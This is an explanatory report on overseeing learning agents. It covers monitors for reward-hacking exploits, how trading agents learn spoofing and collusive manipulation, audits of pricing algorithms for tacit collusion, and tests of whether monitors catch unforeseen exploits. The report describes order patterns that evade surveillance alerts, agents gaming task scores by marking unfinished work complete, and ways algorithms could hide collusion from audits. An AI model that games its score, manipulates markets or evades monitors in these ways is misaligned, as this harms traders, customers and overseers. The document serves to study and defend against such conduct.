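| Reading actions and outputs | Transcript and a statement of the purpose | One extra model call, or a cheap program for known signs | Visible tampering and answers copied into the work | Steps that each look legitimate |
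| Reading the chain of thought as well | Full reasoning, which some companies only summarise | A longer text for the monitor to read | Exploits that the agent plans in writing | Simple habits, accidental exploits and influences the agent does not mention |
| Cutting the reasoning short | Control over the model's reasoning, and a way to score early answers | Many short extra answers for each case | Shortcuts that take less work than the task, including some unknown ones | Exploits that take as much work as the task, and models that write no reasoning |
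| Reading activations | The model's internal numbers and labelled examples | A few milliseconds per case, after collecting examples and training a probe | Exploits similar to the examples, sometimes before the agent finishes | Possibly new kinds of exploit, and other models until someone fits a new probe |
| Estimating early exploit rates | Saved stages of training, example exploits and a second copy of the model | Training the copy and sampling from both models | Rising trends in known types of exploit, in one easy test | Exploit types without examples, and the true rate early in training |

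## Watching trading systems for manipulation

The overseer of a trading system has better records than the support-desk company, because exchanges log every order that a system places, changes or cancels. Market rules exist so that prices reflect what people actually want to buy and sell. It is harder to check whether a system has defeated that purpose, because nobody can observe what a share would have cost without that system's trades. An agent scored on profit may learn to earn more by distorting the price through a series of orders that each look normal.

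### Profiting from one's own effect on the price

*Price impact* is the change in price that a trade or an order causes. Suppose a share costs $10.00 and each order for one share moves the price by a cent before it trades. A trader who buys ten shares one at a time pays $10.01 for the first and $10.10 for the last, or $100.55 in total. If he then sells them one at a time, he pushes the price back down and receives $100.45, a loss of 10 cents. But if a single order for ten shares moves the price by only 3 cents, he can sell all ten together at $10.07, receive $100.70 and gain 15 cents. This gain comes entirely from moving the price and requires no knowledge of the company.

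*Spoofing* means placing orders one intends to cancel, to mislead other traders. Say the cheapest shares on offer cost $10.01 and a trader wants 500 of them. He places an order to sell 5,000 shares at a slightly higher price. Other traders see a large supply and lower their offers to $9.99. He buys his 500 shares for $10 less and cancels the large order before anyone accepts it.

An agent can learn to spoof without any concept of spoofing. In some early attempts, it may by chance cancel a large order just after buying. If those attempts are profitable, training reinforces the sequence, just as it reinforced early closing on the support desk. The score doesn't show whether the agent ever had a use for the cancelled order.

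*TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2022 experiment in which David Byrd used reinforcement learning to train a trader in a simulated market. The trader discovered spoofing, and Byrd also trained a program to recognise spoofing and discourage it. A recogniser that affects training becomes part of the score the trader learns to maximise, so the overseer would need a separate monitor to find out whether the trader had stopped spoofing or had learned a form that the recogniser misses.

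### How noise hides the opportunity

*Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo, 2026) is the most detailed test of learned manipulation. It uses "price manipulation" as finance theorists do, to mean a series of trades in which the trader starts and ends with no shares and makes an expected profit purely from the trades' own effect on the price. Such trading might not count as manipulation in court.

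Their simulated market works like the ten-share example. A trade ten times as large moves the price only 1.26 times as much, plus random noise. The researchers chose to exaggerate the curve, though studies of real trades have also found that impact grows less than proportionally with size. The agent has 21 steps in which to buy or sell, must finish with no shares, and is given only the price, the step number and its current holding. It trained on 500 rounds.

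The researchers compared it with a conventional method that used the correct equations for the market but estimated the constants from 500 or 5,000 sample orders. They also ran an optimiser that was given the exact constants. The table gives the average profit per round, in units of 0.0001, from tests of 1,000 new rounds.

| Noise in the price | Learning agent | Estimates from 500 orders | Estimates from 5,000 orders | Known constants |
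|---|---|---|---|---|
| High (0.0168) | 11 | −5,942 | −4,082 | 48 |
| Medium (0.003) | 5 | −2,562 | 1 | 25 |
| Low (0.002) | 5 | −1,071 | 13 | 23 |

At medium noise, the learning agent did better than an optimiser that had the right equations and ten times as much data. The agent's profit was small but steady enough to distinguish from luck, while the optimiser's larger profit varied too much for that. The optimiser did worse because it estimated price impact poorly. The paper's example estimates imply that a trade ten times as large moves the price about 6 times as much when estimated from 500 orders, or about 3 times as much from 5,000, when the true figure was 1.26. At low noise, the optimiser could estimate the constants in its equations well from 5,000 orders, and it outperformed the agent.

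High noise made manipulation hard for everyone. Even when a manipulator knew the market perfectly, 1,000 rounds were too few to distinguish its profit from zero. The high noise level is the realistic one, derived from the price movements of Microsoft shares in April 2018. The agent's profit was detectable only when the noise was less than a fifth of that level.

There is also a problem with the reward, which at each step was:

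reward = price × amount bought − cost factor × (amount bought)²

A purchase costs money, but this formula counts it as a gain, so it rewards the agent for buying at every step. The agent must end with no shares, so it learned to buy for 20 steps and then sell everything at once. When Tsaknaki and colleagues reversed the sign of the first term, the agent sold for 20 steps and bought at the end, which is equally profitable in this market. The agent did learn by itself to trade in smaller amounts, but the reward already favoured a profitable pattern, so the experiment is fairly weak evidence that agents will discover manipulation when rewarded only for profit.

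### Several agents at once

A group of trading agents may be able to manipulate a price even when no single agent could. *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026) describes simulations that Goldstein ran with Winston Dou and Yan Ji. Each simulated speculator keeps a table of the expected payoff of every action in every situation, and updates it after each trade. A simple version only reacts to past results, while a more advanced one also plans ahead. The simulations tested whether several of these planners could manipulate a price together.

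The market included followers, who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall. When the asset's real value increased, the planners bought together and pushed the price above that value. The followers then bought too, and the planners gradually sold at a profit. The speculators never communicated. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025), an earlier paper by the same researchers, had found that simulated speculators can also sustain collusive profits without an agreement.

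*Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) gives two reasons why such a scheme should be difficult. Once the price is far too high, each speculator has an incentive to abandon the plan. If no large bubble forms, the others have little means of punishing one who deviates. The planners overcame both problems when the followers reacted strongly to past prices.

Goldstein considers such experiments a credible guide to real markets because an algorithm has no information about whether it is in a laboratory, whereas people may act differently when they know they are being studied. A larger worry is that the result depends on how the followers behave and how many there are, both of which the researchers chose.

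None of these studies documents a learning agent manipulating a real market. It is hard to tell from market data whether this has happened because, as Goldstein points out, researchers don't know which traders use which algorithms. An analyst might find a suspicious pattern in real orders and still be unable to tell whether a person designed it or an agent learned it.

### Whether manipulation requires an intention

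A human spoofer secretly breaks a rule by placing orders with the intention of canceling them before they trade. The US derivatives regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, treats that intention as material, so an investigator looks for evidence of what the trader meant to do. When an AI agent learns the strategy, there may be no person who intended to cancel the orders. The firm may have asked for profit, and the agent may have learned to place and cancel orders in a way that causes other traders the same harm as spoofing. If the rule covers only intended deception, the agent's strategy exploits a loophole.

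Regulators have relied on evidence of intent or explicit communication because people find it hard to coordinate without them. Goldstein argues that this approach may have to change for algorithms, which can learn to coordinate without either.

One alternative is to prohibit the effect. The EU's Market Abuse Regulation partly does this, since it also covers orders that give, or are likely to give, misleading signals about supply or demand. But an effect on prices doesn't by itself distinguish manipulation from honest trading. *TradeGauntlet* includes a patient market maker, a trader that earns money by offering both to buy and to sell. In a simulation fitted to Microsoft shares, the market maker gained 10.7 units from the market's reaction to its own orders, while a manipulative pattern found by an automated search gained 2.8.

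Those who think existing law is adequate point to the duties it places on firms. The US Securities and Exchange Commission requires brokers with market access to apply controls to orders before they reach the market. FINRA, which oversees American brokers, has rules on supervision. In 2015 it suggested that firms have trading code tested independently of its developers, and in 2024 it stated that existing obligations apply to generative AI. EU rules for algorithmic trading cover testing, the adequacy of surveillance and the replay of order data. Under duties like these, a regulator can act against a firm for never testing its agent, and does not have to prove that anyone intended to manipulate a price.

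The duties are weaker against an unforeseen exploit because nobody has written a test for it. They also apply to each firm separately, while the planners in the Wharton simulations did their damage jointly. *The Agentic Regulator* (Kurshan, Balch and Byrd, 2025) adds that traditional reviews often validate a model once and then check it periodically, although an agent may keep learning. Under existing rules, a firm with an untested agent would therefore have a poor defence, but a firm that had tested diligently and still released an agent with a new kind of strategy might have a good one.

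### From order records to human review

Surveillance begins with a record of each order's time, account, price and size, and of every later change, cancellation or trade. Completed trades are not enough, because a spoofer cancels the misleading order before it trades. Software then searches the records for patterns. Nandi and colleagues use four:

- An account places one large order near the best price, trades on the opposite side, and soon cancels the large order.
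- It does the same with orders at three or more different prices.
- It does the same with several smaller orders that are large in total.
- It trades with itself, as both buyer and seller (a *self-match*).

The first three patterns substitute for evidence of intent. They rely on the order of events, since an honest trader has less reason to cancel an order just after trading in the other direction. But honest market makers also cancel orders constantly as prices change, so an alert can only be a reason to investigate.

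A trader can place misleading orders on one exchange and profit on another, or in a related contract such as an option, so each exchange has only part of the evidence. Kurshan and colleagues propose that regulators run their own monitoring programs that combine anonymised data from many firms and look for collusive or destabilising patterns. Anonymised data might reveal a pattern, but a regulator would still need to identify the accounts to investigate.

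Finally, a human reviewer has to decide whether there is an innocent explanation. She can question a human trader and read their messages, but for an agent she needs its saved inputs, the orders that controls rejected and the software version it was running. She can then replay the episode with one change. If the agent places the large sell order only when it is about to buy, and never when it has shares to sell, the order probably had no honest purpose.

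### Comparing controls order by order

A firm can also block orders before they reach the market. *TradeGauntlet* calls this kind of control a *gate* and compares gates with alerts in a simulated market. The agents were Anthropic's language models Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, which made a decision every minute in 12-minute sessions. Some agents had to buy 40 lots (a lot is a fixed number of shares) cheaply, and others acted as market makers. In half of the 1,680 sessions, the instructions included a one-sentence reminder about conduct.

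The strictest gate capped the size of each order and an account's total orders on each side. It also limited how many price levels the account could use and rejected self-matches. No buying session produced an alert. The table gives the results for market making, where "volume" is the average number of lots that the agent both bought and sold.

| Model and instructions | Alerts, no gate | Alerts, strictest gate | Volume, no gate | Volume, strictest gate |
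|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku, task only | 2 of 120 | 0 of 120 | 13.3 | 14.0 |
| Haiku, with reminder | 1 of 120 | 0 of 120 | 10.9 | 10.5 |
| Sonnet, task only | 10 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 22.9 | 18.1 |
| Sonnet, with reminder | 2 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 20.4 | 18.7 |

All the alerts were for self-matches, in which an agent's new order met one of its own earlier orders. There were none with the gate on, but this doesn't show how the agents behaved, because the gate rejects exactly the orders that would set off the alert. The alert for total size can't go off with the gate on either, because it is set at three times the normal quantity on offer and the gate stops the account at twice the normal quantity. If a firm reported zero alerts to its regulator, that figure would only reflect how the firm had set its gate.

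The gate also reduced Sonnet's volume by about 15%, mostly because Sonnet tended to quote at several prices at once. The cap on total orders, the gate's main addition, caused only 9 of the 89 rejections. The reminder cut Sonnet's alerts with no clear loss of volume, but it made Haiku trade less without any detectable benefit. An overseer would have to test such a reminder separately on each model.

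The two models had legitimate tasks and had not been trained to make a profit in this market, so their good behaviour doesn't show how agents trained by reinforcement learning would behave. To test the controls further, Nandi and colleagues ran automated searches for order patterns that gain from moving the price. The searches found patterns that set off none of the four alerts in any of 2,400 test sessions, though these patterns lost money overall because the gain was smaller than the cost of trading. Sonnet refused to do the searching in all 240 rounds, but one model's refusal doesn't stop a simple search program from finding such patterns.

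A classifier trained on similar patterns caught all 2,400 sessions. It also flagged 15 of 100 sessions by a large, honest market maker. Suppose a regulator examines 1,000 sessions by large market makers, 10 of them manipulative. The classifier would flag those 10 and about 149 honest ones, so only 6% of the flagged sessions would be manipulative. The perfect catch rate is also less impressive than it seems, because the test patterns came from the same family as the training patterns, as they did for the best scores in *RH-Detect*.

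All these results depend on how the simulated market reacts to orders. Nandi and colleagues fitted that reaction to data from five Nasdaq stocks on a single day in 2012. In a second simulator, where prices move only because other simulated traders respond, an order six times as large had about the same effect on the price after one second. If real markets behave like the second simulator, the first exaggerates how much a trader can gain from large misleading orders.

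### Why volatility can miss persistent stress

A regulator who cannot identify suspicious accounts may watch the whole market instead. Two common statistics are *volatility*, which measures how much returns vary, and *value-at-risk*, the loss that a position should exceed only on a small, fixed share of days. Aldridge (2026), in *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets*, argues that such statistics cannot show how long a period of stress will last. In her model, the return in each period is:

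return = push × direction of the last return + noise

The direction is +1 after a rise and −1 after a fall. If most traders go with the last move, the push is positive, so a fall tends to lead to another fall. If most go against it, the push is negative, so a fall tends to lead to a rise.

In a herding market, trading pushes the price in the direction of its last move. Consider a second market where the push is equally large but goes against the last move. In both markets, half of the periods get an upward push and half a downward one, so returns have the same distribution, with the same volatility, value-at-risk and frequency of large losses. Trading volume is also the same. But if the push is as large as the typical noise, a fall follows a fall 84% of the time in the herding market and 16% of the time in the other. Runs of falling prices last 6.3 periods on average in the herding market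 and 1.2 in the other.

The regulator can tell the two apart by counting how often one return has the same direction as the last. For normally distributed noise at least as large as the push, Aldridge proves that this many observations are enough:

observations = 9 × (noise / push)² × ln(1 / chance of error)

A regulator that accepts a 5% chance of error needs 27 observations to detect a push on prices as large as the noise, and about 2,700 to detect one a tenth as large. Collecting 2,700 hourly prices takes nearly four months in a market that never closes.

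The proof assumes that the noise is symmetrical and has the same typical size in every period, whatever happened before, but real markets have calm and turbulent spells. Aldridge reports hourly data on three cryptocurrencies from March 2024 to February 2026, in which successive returns showed no significant tendency to continue or reverse. Even so, runs of hours with losses above 2% lasted 1.09 to 1.13 hours on average, compared with the 1.02 to 1.04 expected if the hours were independent. She attributes the difference to turbulent hours clustering, which her model excludes.

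In such a market, stress can persist without herding, and recent volatility helps predict that stress. The result also compares two markets whose pushes are already equally strong. If herding grew from nothing until the push matched the noise, volatility would rise by about 41%. A regulator would notice the rise but couldn't tell from volatility alone whether herding had caused it. The argument is a good reason to add a test of successive returns, but volatility is still useful. Neither statistic can establish manipulation, since honest traders can follow a herd too.

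The model also suggests that testing agents one at a time could miss the harm they do to others. A herd-following agent sells after each fall, so its own run of losses ends within two periods, but its selling prolongs the fall for everyone else. Agents that seek only profit can also start following the herd. In one simulation, the share of them trading with the herd fell from 15% to about 1%. When the share started at 40%, it rose to 98%, and runs of falling prices lengthened from 2.6 to 3.6 periods.

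### The Bank of England's position

In *Financial Stability in Focus* (April 2025), the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that advanced AI trading strategies could lead firms to take increasingly similar positions and act alike under stress, which would amplify a shock. This could happen even if every firm managed its own risks well, because firms may lack the information or incentive to consider the whole market.

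A year and a half ago, the committee judged that autonomous AI trading models did not yet appear to be widely used in production, but thought it plausible that firms would come to use them. Nandi and colleagues note that brokers have begun to let AI agents place and cancel orders for customers, and cite a September 2026 announcement by the US broker Robinhood.

The Bank of England planned to track these risks by combining a regular survey of firms with information from supervisors, market participants and an AI consortium. The 2024 survey is a weak source on learned strategies because about half of the firms that responded said they only partly understood the AI they used. Such a firm can report that it has a trading agent but may not be able to report what the agent has learned to do. Supervisors could learn more if firms also marked orders from agents that learn. They could then compare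 those orders with other traders' orders in the same market and look for the patterns that have so far appeared in simulations.

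## Auditing pricing algorithms for collusion

Petrol stations, online shops and landlords also use software to set prices, and some of it learns from the profit it makes, as trading agents do. Competition authorities oversee this pricing under cartel law, whose purpose is to make sellers compete so that customers don't pay inflated prices. The law's wording is narrower than its purpose, because in the United States and many other countries the authority generally has to show that the sellers agreed to keep prices up.

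Courts look for an agreement because they can establish that people met or exchanged messages, but they can't read sellers' minds. Economists call it *tacit collusion* when sellers keep prices high just by watching and responding to each other's prices. The US Supreme Court has said this is not unlawful in itself. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, add that judges saw no workable remedy, since a court can hardly order a firm to ignore how its competitors will react.

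Suppose two hotels both charge more on weekdays. If the managers fixed the rates by telephone, they secretly broke the law. If each hotel charges more because business travellers fill its rooms, the prices rise together, but lawmakers would accept that. The third case exploits a loophole: each hotel's software has learned that a price cut starts a price war, so both keep their rates high without any contact. The US Justice Department's 2024 lawsuit against RealPage, which sells rent-setting software, alleged that landlords shared confidential information through the software. That would be a form of communication, so the lawsuit was not about the third case.

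### Evidence that algorithms learn to collude

The best-known experiment is by Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. Two simulated sellers each chose from 15 prices. Each used Q-learning, which relies on a table of expected payoffs like those of Goldstein's simulated speculators, and took account of the prices both sellers charged last time. Nobody told the algorithms to collude, and they could not communicate. The researchers measured the result as:

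profit gain = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

Competitive profit is what the sellers earn when neither could earn more in a single round by changing only its own price. Monopoly profit is what they earn if they set prices as one firm. Across a wide range of learning settings, the sellers' gain over competitive profit was between 70% and 90% of the difference between the two. When one seller cut its price, the other did too, and both then gradually raised their prices back to the old level. The gain almost disappeared when the researchers removed the algorithms' memory of past prices, which suggests that the threat of retaliation was keeping prices up.

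Learning took hundreds of thousands of rounds, or several years if a round lasts a few minutes, although prices began to rise much sooner. The coordination was specific to each pair. When the researchers matched algorithms with new rivals, the gain fell from 85% to about 20%, then recovered quite quickly. Other researchers doubt that the algorithms were colluding. Hartline and colleagues cite Abada and Lambin, who found that prices can look collusive because the algorithms explored too little. They also cite den Boer and colleagues, who thought the simulations gave insufficient evidence of collusive strategies.

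*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) studied a real market, German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Stations without local competitors did not raise their margins after adopting it. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted it. A 2020 working paper by Assad and colleagues put the rise at 28% in markets with two stations. Better demand forecasting can't easily explain this pattern, because it should have helped a lone station too.

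However, the researchers had to infer which stations used the software from sudden changes in how they set prices, and they couldn't see the strategies. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023) discusses another route to high prices, in which stations buy from the same software company and that company coordinates them. In that case, the authority might find an agreement after all.

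Language models can set prices too. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer in which pricing agents told to maximise profit reached prices above the competitive level without communicating. According to Xu and colleagues, the price rises reported in this field are around 22%, but only 7% to 10% when the competing agents differ. A language model's training text probably includes advice on pricing, so its high prices may come partly from that text rather than from anything it learned about its rival.

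Most of this evidence comes from markets with two sellers. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), a study of language-model sellers, notes that theory and laboratory experiments suggest collusion is harder with more firms. But Calvano and colleagues still found substantial collusion with three or four firms.

### When the authority sees only prices

An authority whose only evidence is prices can compare them with an estimate of competitive prices, if it knows the sellers' costs and how many customers they would lose by charging more. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, simulated two sellers with costs of 0.10 and 0.20 per unit. The competitive prices were 0.50 and 0.55, but two Q-learning algorithms mostly settled on 0.60 and 0.65. An authority that knew the costs could tell that both prices were too high. Without that information, it could not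 distinguish the 0.60 from the competitive price of a seller with higher costs.

High prices can have causes other than collusion. *Who Leads and Who Collects* cites work by Brown and MacKay in which prices rose for all sellers when only some adopted faster pricing technology. A price comparison is therefore a reason to ask for more records, but it is seldom proof of collusion.

### The regret test

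If the seller also hands over its sales records, the authority can check whether it passed up easy profits. A seller that competes will cut its price when a cut would pay at its rivals' current prices. One that colludes will hold back, because it expects retaliation. *Calibrated regret* measures the profit it gave up. For each price the seller used, the authority finds the one replacement that would have earned most on the days when it charged that price, leaving the rivals' prices as they were. Then it adds up the gains:

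calibrated regret = sum over all prices used of (share of days at that price × daily gain from its best replacement)

The daily profit at any price is (price − cost) × sales at that price.

Suppose a shop can charge $4, $5 or $6 for an item that costs it $2. Over 100 days, it charged $6 on 60 days and $5 on the other 40. The table shows the daily profit it would have made at each price, with the number of sales in brackets.

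| Days | At $4 | At $5 | At $6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days when it charged $6 | $120 (60) | $150 (50) | $120 (30) |
| 40 days when it charged $5 | $70 (35) | $90 (30) | $60 (15) |

On each of the first 60 days, the shop would have earned $30 more by charging $5. On the other 40 days, it chose the best price. Its calibrated regret is 0.6 × $30 + 0.4 × $0, or $18 a day. A seller passes the test that Hartline and colleagues propose if its regret is close to zero. A good algorithm's regret should shrink towards zero as it learns.

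The test looks at each price separately because sellers know things about their customers. In one example from the 2024 paper, a seller can recognise customers who won't pay much. It charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66, the same as its rival. No single price would have earned it more, so a test that compares its record with the best single price would pass it. Calibrated regret reveals the collusion because the seller would have earned more by charging 0.60 whenever it charged 0.66. The 2025 paper proves that the single-price test can fail even when neither seller has such knowledge.

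The authority can't observe what the shop would have sold at $5 on a day when it charged $6. It can estimate this if the algorithm varies its prices at random and records the probability of each. If the algorithm charges $5 with a 10% chance and sells 50 items when it does, the authority counts 500 sales on those days and zero on the others, which gives the correct average of 50. If the algorithm never charges a price, the 2025 version uses the highest sales possible at that price. Sales at $5 cannot exceed the 60 sales at $4, so the authority would assume 60 sales at $5 and a daily gain of $60 instead of $30. A seller with sparse records is therefore more likely to fail the audit.

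The estimate needs a lot of data. With three prices, each used at least 10% of the time, a threshold of 5% of the highest price and a 5% chance of error, about 5 million rounds are enough according to the formula in the 2025 paper. A petrol station that changed its price every hour would need almost 600 years to collect that many. Fewer rounds may be enough in practice, but Hartline and colleagues recommend the test mainly for online markets with very frequent sales.

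Uncertainty about costs is a more basic weakness. Suppose the shop's item had cost $4 instead of $2. On the first 60 days, the shop would have made $60 a day at $6 and only $50 at $5, so $6 would have been the right price. On the other 40 days, $5 would have been as good as any price. With a cost of $4, or any cost between $3.50 and $4, the regret calculated from the same sales records is zero. The authority has to allow for every plausible cost and uses the one most favourable to the seller, so the shop passes if the authority can't rule out a cost of $3.50.

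This also happened in the simulation. At the first seller's true cost of 0.10, the estimated regret was about 0.012, but at an assumed cost of 0.30 it was about 0.003. With a threshold of 0.006, the seller fails if the authority knows its cost but passes if the authority has to accept 0.30 as possible. This result didn't require anyone to lie, because the algorithm had the correct cost throughout. The authority would have to investigate costs separately, for example through invoices.

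A seller can also fail the test because its algorithm is bad at setting prices. Hartline and colleagues consider this acceptable because good algorithms are easy to obtain. It would still be harsh to treat an incompetent seller as a colluder, and high regret is stronger evidence of collusion when several competitors have it at once. The authority has to test all of them anyway, because one seller can manipulate a rival into charging high prices even though the rival passes the test.

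### Querying the strategy

Sales records show only how an algorithm responded to prices that actually occurred. They may not show how it would respond to a price cut, because sellers who are colluding successfully don't cut prices. *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (Eschenbaum and Meylahn, 2026), a preliminary draft from August, proposes that the authority take a fixed copy of each seller's algorithm, give it every possible combination of last period's prices, and record the price it would charge next.

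The authority then draws each combination of prices as a dot, with an arrow to the combination that would follow. If two sellers can each charge one of three prices, there are nine combinations. Under plain competition, all nine arrows may lead straight to the dot where both charge the low price. In one collusive example, both sellers keep charging the high price once they reach it. From any other dot, they go to the low price as a punishment before returning to the high one.

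Eschenbaum and Meylahn turned these differences into measures that require no knowledge of costs, demand or even which prices are high. They calculated the measures first for all 101 equilibria of a three-price game, meaning the pairs of strategies in which neither seller would gain by changing only its own, and then for 1,800 pairs of Q-learning algorithms trained with 15 prices. The last two columns give each measure's correlation with the profit gain.

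| Measure | Competitive example | Collusive example | 101 equilibria | 1,800 trained pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most routes through any one dot on the way to rest | 1 | 8 | 0.94 | 0.67 |
| Arrows leading directly to the resting dot | 9 | 2 | −0.83 | −0.67 |
| Average steps to the resting dot | 0.89 | 1.67 | 0.87 | 0.57 |

The correlations for trained algorithms are strong enough to help choose whom to investigate, but not to establish collusion. They varied with how much weight the 1,800 pairs gave to future profit. The correlations were close to zero among pairs that gave it little weight, which hardly colluded. Among pairs that gave it the most weight, the first two measures had correlations of 0.73 and −0.56.

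The method misses sellers who respond to a price cut by staying at the low price forever. In the three-price game, 27 of the 28 equilibria that the method classifies as competitive contain a hidden collusive arrangement of this kind, though the trained algorithms rarely learned one. The method also has no established threshold, and a bottleneck in the graph may reflect an innocent operational limit. With 15 prices, the number of combinations grows from 225 for two sellers with a memory of one period to more than 11 million for three sellers with a memory of two periods. Real algorithms may also keep learning or choose prices at random, which a fixed copy with one response per combination can't represent.

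Calvano and colleagues suggested a related approach, in which agencies demand the algorithms and run them in a simulation of the market. Hartline and colleagues object that nobody can try more than a small share of the possible inputs, and that a firm could hide collusive behaviour from the test, as Volkswagen did with its emissions. The drop in profits after rematching also suggests that an algorithm that colludes with its usual rival might set competitive prices against a rival built by the authority, so the authority should test the actual competitors together.

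### Why one firm's records may not be enough

In July 2026, Xu and colleagues published a proof about tests that examine one firm at a time. The proof covers auctions in which the highest bidder wins and pays its bid, so collusion harms the seller. Suppose two firms each bid $8 half the time and $10 the other half. The table shows two ways their bids could combine over 100 auctions.

| Pattern | Both bid $10 | Only A bids $10 | Only B bids $10 | Both bid $8 |
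|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent bids | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Matching bids | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 |

Firms A and B each bid $10 in 50 auctions whether their bids are independent or matching, so an authority that examines either firm alone sees the same distribution of bids. But the seller receives $10 in 75 auctions when the bids are independent and in only 50 when they match, so matching lowers its average revenue from $9.50 to $9.00.

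According to the proof, a test that uses only one firm's bids flags matching firms exactly as often as it flags honest ones, no matter how much data it has. A test that compares the two firms' bids auction by auction can easily detect the match, as it did in the researchers' simulations.

The proof assumes that each firm's own bids follow exactly the distribution they would under competition, and that the link between firms is independent from one auction to the next. If the link persists, a test could find a pattern in each firm's own record. The result does not apply to the German petrol stations or to Calvano's algorithms, because their own prices rose. It also does not show that matching would be profitable for shops that post prices. Even in auctions, the bidding firms gain only under certain conditions, because an outside bidder can capture some of what the seller loses.

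Xu and colleagues argue that the regret test would also miss matching bids. Honest firms already have some regret because their bids vary for reasons the authority can't explain, and in simulations matching did not increase that regret. Xu and colleagues leave the general claim as a conjecture.

Nobody has yet shown that firms conspire in this way. Researchers ran 20 language models from 19 developers in a simulated auction, each with three different sets of instructions. After they removed the influence of public information, the bids of two agents using the same model had an average correlation of 0.053, compared with 0.0001 for agents using different models. The effect was real but small, and it varied between developers.

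They also examined 77,684 bids in auctions on Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network where firms bid to have their block of transactions chosen. Five pairs of bidders made bids with correlations as high as 0.992 and hardly ever outbid each other. Each pair was a single operator using two names, which is lawful. A test that compared firms' bids would have flagged these pairs first, so the authority needs to know who operates each bidder before it accuses anyone.

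### What to demand and what it exposes

To run all of these tests, an authority would need several kinds of records from every competitor in the market, covering the same period:

- every price with its time and the resulting sales, and the probabilities from which the algorithm drew the price
- evidence of costs, such as supplier invoices
- a list of the data that the algorithm uses, because *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) finds that collusion depends strongly on this when sellers change prices at different times
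- a fixed copy of the algorithm to query, with proof that it is the version in use
- the owner of each seller, the supplier of its software and any language model underneath

Firms will object that audits would expose trade secrets. The objection is strongest for source code, which is hard to examine and reveals little about how a neural network will behave. The regret test needs no code, and the 2025 version can sometimes estimate the probabilities from the prices if the algorithm changes slowly. Eschenbaum and Meylahn propose a query interface so that firms can keep their code and training data private.

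Their method still reveals a lot, since a complete set of answers shows how a firm would respond to every move by its rivals. If competitors obtained it, they would know which price cuts would bring retaliation, and could collude more easily. The authority should therefore hold the records itself and never share one firm's data with another. It could start with data on prices and sales, and demand query access only if those data give it a reason to.

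## Testing whether a monitor catches exploits nobody foresaw

An overseer can easily measure a monitor's catch rate on known exploits. If the support-desk company runs its monitor on 100 old cases of early closing and the monitor flags 95, it will probably keep catching early closing. But the company also needs to know whether the monitor would catch a trick nobody has thought of, and it has no examples to test with.

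The best substitute for testing a monitor on unforeseen exploits is for the company to set aside some known exploits, build the monitor without them, and then check whether it flags them.

### How to run the test

Suppose the company knows of three exploits: closing tickets early, splitting one complaint into several easy tickets, and marking difficult tickets as duplicates. It could run the test in five steps:

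1. Collect examples of each type of exploit, along with honest cases that include failures as well as successes.
2. Label every case using evidence that the monitor won't see, such as the follow-up calls. Label attempted exploits even if they failed.
3. Withhold a whole type, say the false duplicates. Nobody may use it to write the monitor's instructions, train the monitor or set its threshold.
4. Fix the false-alarm rate by choosing the threshold at which the monitor flags a set share of the honest cases, say 2%.
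5. Measure the catch rate on the withheld type, then rebuild the monitor with a different type withheld and repeat.

Testing whether a monitor catches unforeseen exploits requires withholding whole types of exploit, not just random cases. *hacktrace* tested its monitors on new programming problems but on the same kinds of shortcut, so its high scores are not evidence about new kinds. Quan and colleagues used a stricter test, leaving out one whole dataset at a time, but the remaining datasets could still contain the same types of exploit as the one left out.

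The false-alarm rate has to be fixed when comparing catch rates, because a monitor that flags everything catches every exploit. When Quan and colleagues applied the same cut-off score to six language models, the share of honest cases flagged ranged from 2% to 35%, so the models' catch rates at that cut-off are not comparable.

The overseer should also report the catch rate for each withheld type separately. Suppose a monitor catches 98% of 400 cases of one type but only 20% of 100 cases spread over four others. Its overall catch rate is 82%, even though it misses 80 of the 100 cases from those four types.

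If the monitor is a language model, it may have read about a withheld exploit in training, so recently published exploits make a better test.

### Telling an exploit from an honest failure

Honest failures are the hardest cases to label because they can leave the same gap between score and real progress as an exploit. A monitor that flags every such gap will overwhelm its reviewers with ordinary errors. Kezendirane (2026), in *Hacking or Just Failing?*, built a small task where honest failures could be distinguished from exploits. An agent had to match customer orders with delivery records, and its score was the share of orders on its list that it had marked complete. It could also remove orders from the list or mark an order complete without doing the work.

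The table shows three example episodes with six orders. In each, the agent scored 100% but had correctly completed only half of the orders.

| What the agent did | Score | Score after undoing the suspected exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Worked on all six orders but made mistakes in three | 100% | 100% |
| Completed three orders and marked all six complete | 100% | 50% |
| Completed three orders and removed the others from the list | 100% | 50% |

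To label an episode, a program replayed the agent's actions, undid any suspected exploit in the final state and calculated the score again. If the score fell, the exploit had worked. In the first episode there was nothing to undo, so the program labelled it an honest failure. These labels describe only behaviour, so they can't distinguish a deliberate shortcut from confusion.

Kezendirane then collected 60 episodes from a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, which had not been told to cheat. The episodes included 14 attempted exploits and 35 honest failures. The monitors were the same Llama model and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, each tested with two prompts. One prompt listed the two known exploits, and the other defined manipulation as any action that raises the score without real progress. For comparison, a simple program checked for the same two exploits.

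| Monitor | Exploits caught, of 14 | Honest failures flagged, of 35 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, known exploits listed | 13 | 20 | 0.70 |
| Llama, general definition | 4 | 0 | 0.64 |
| Gemini, known exploits listed | 6 | 1 | 0.84 |
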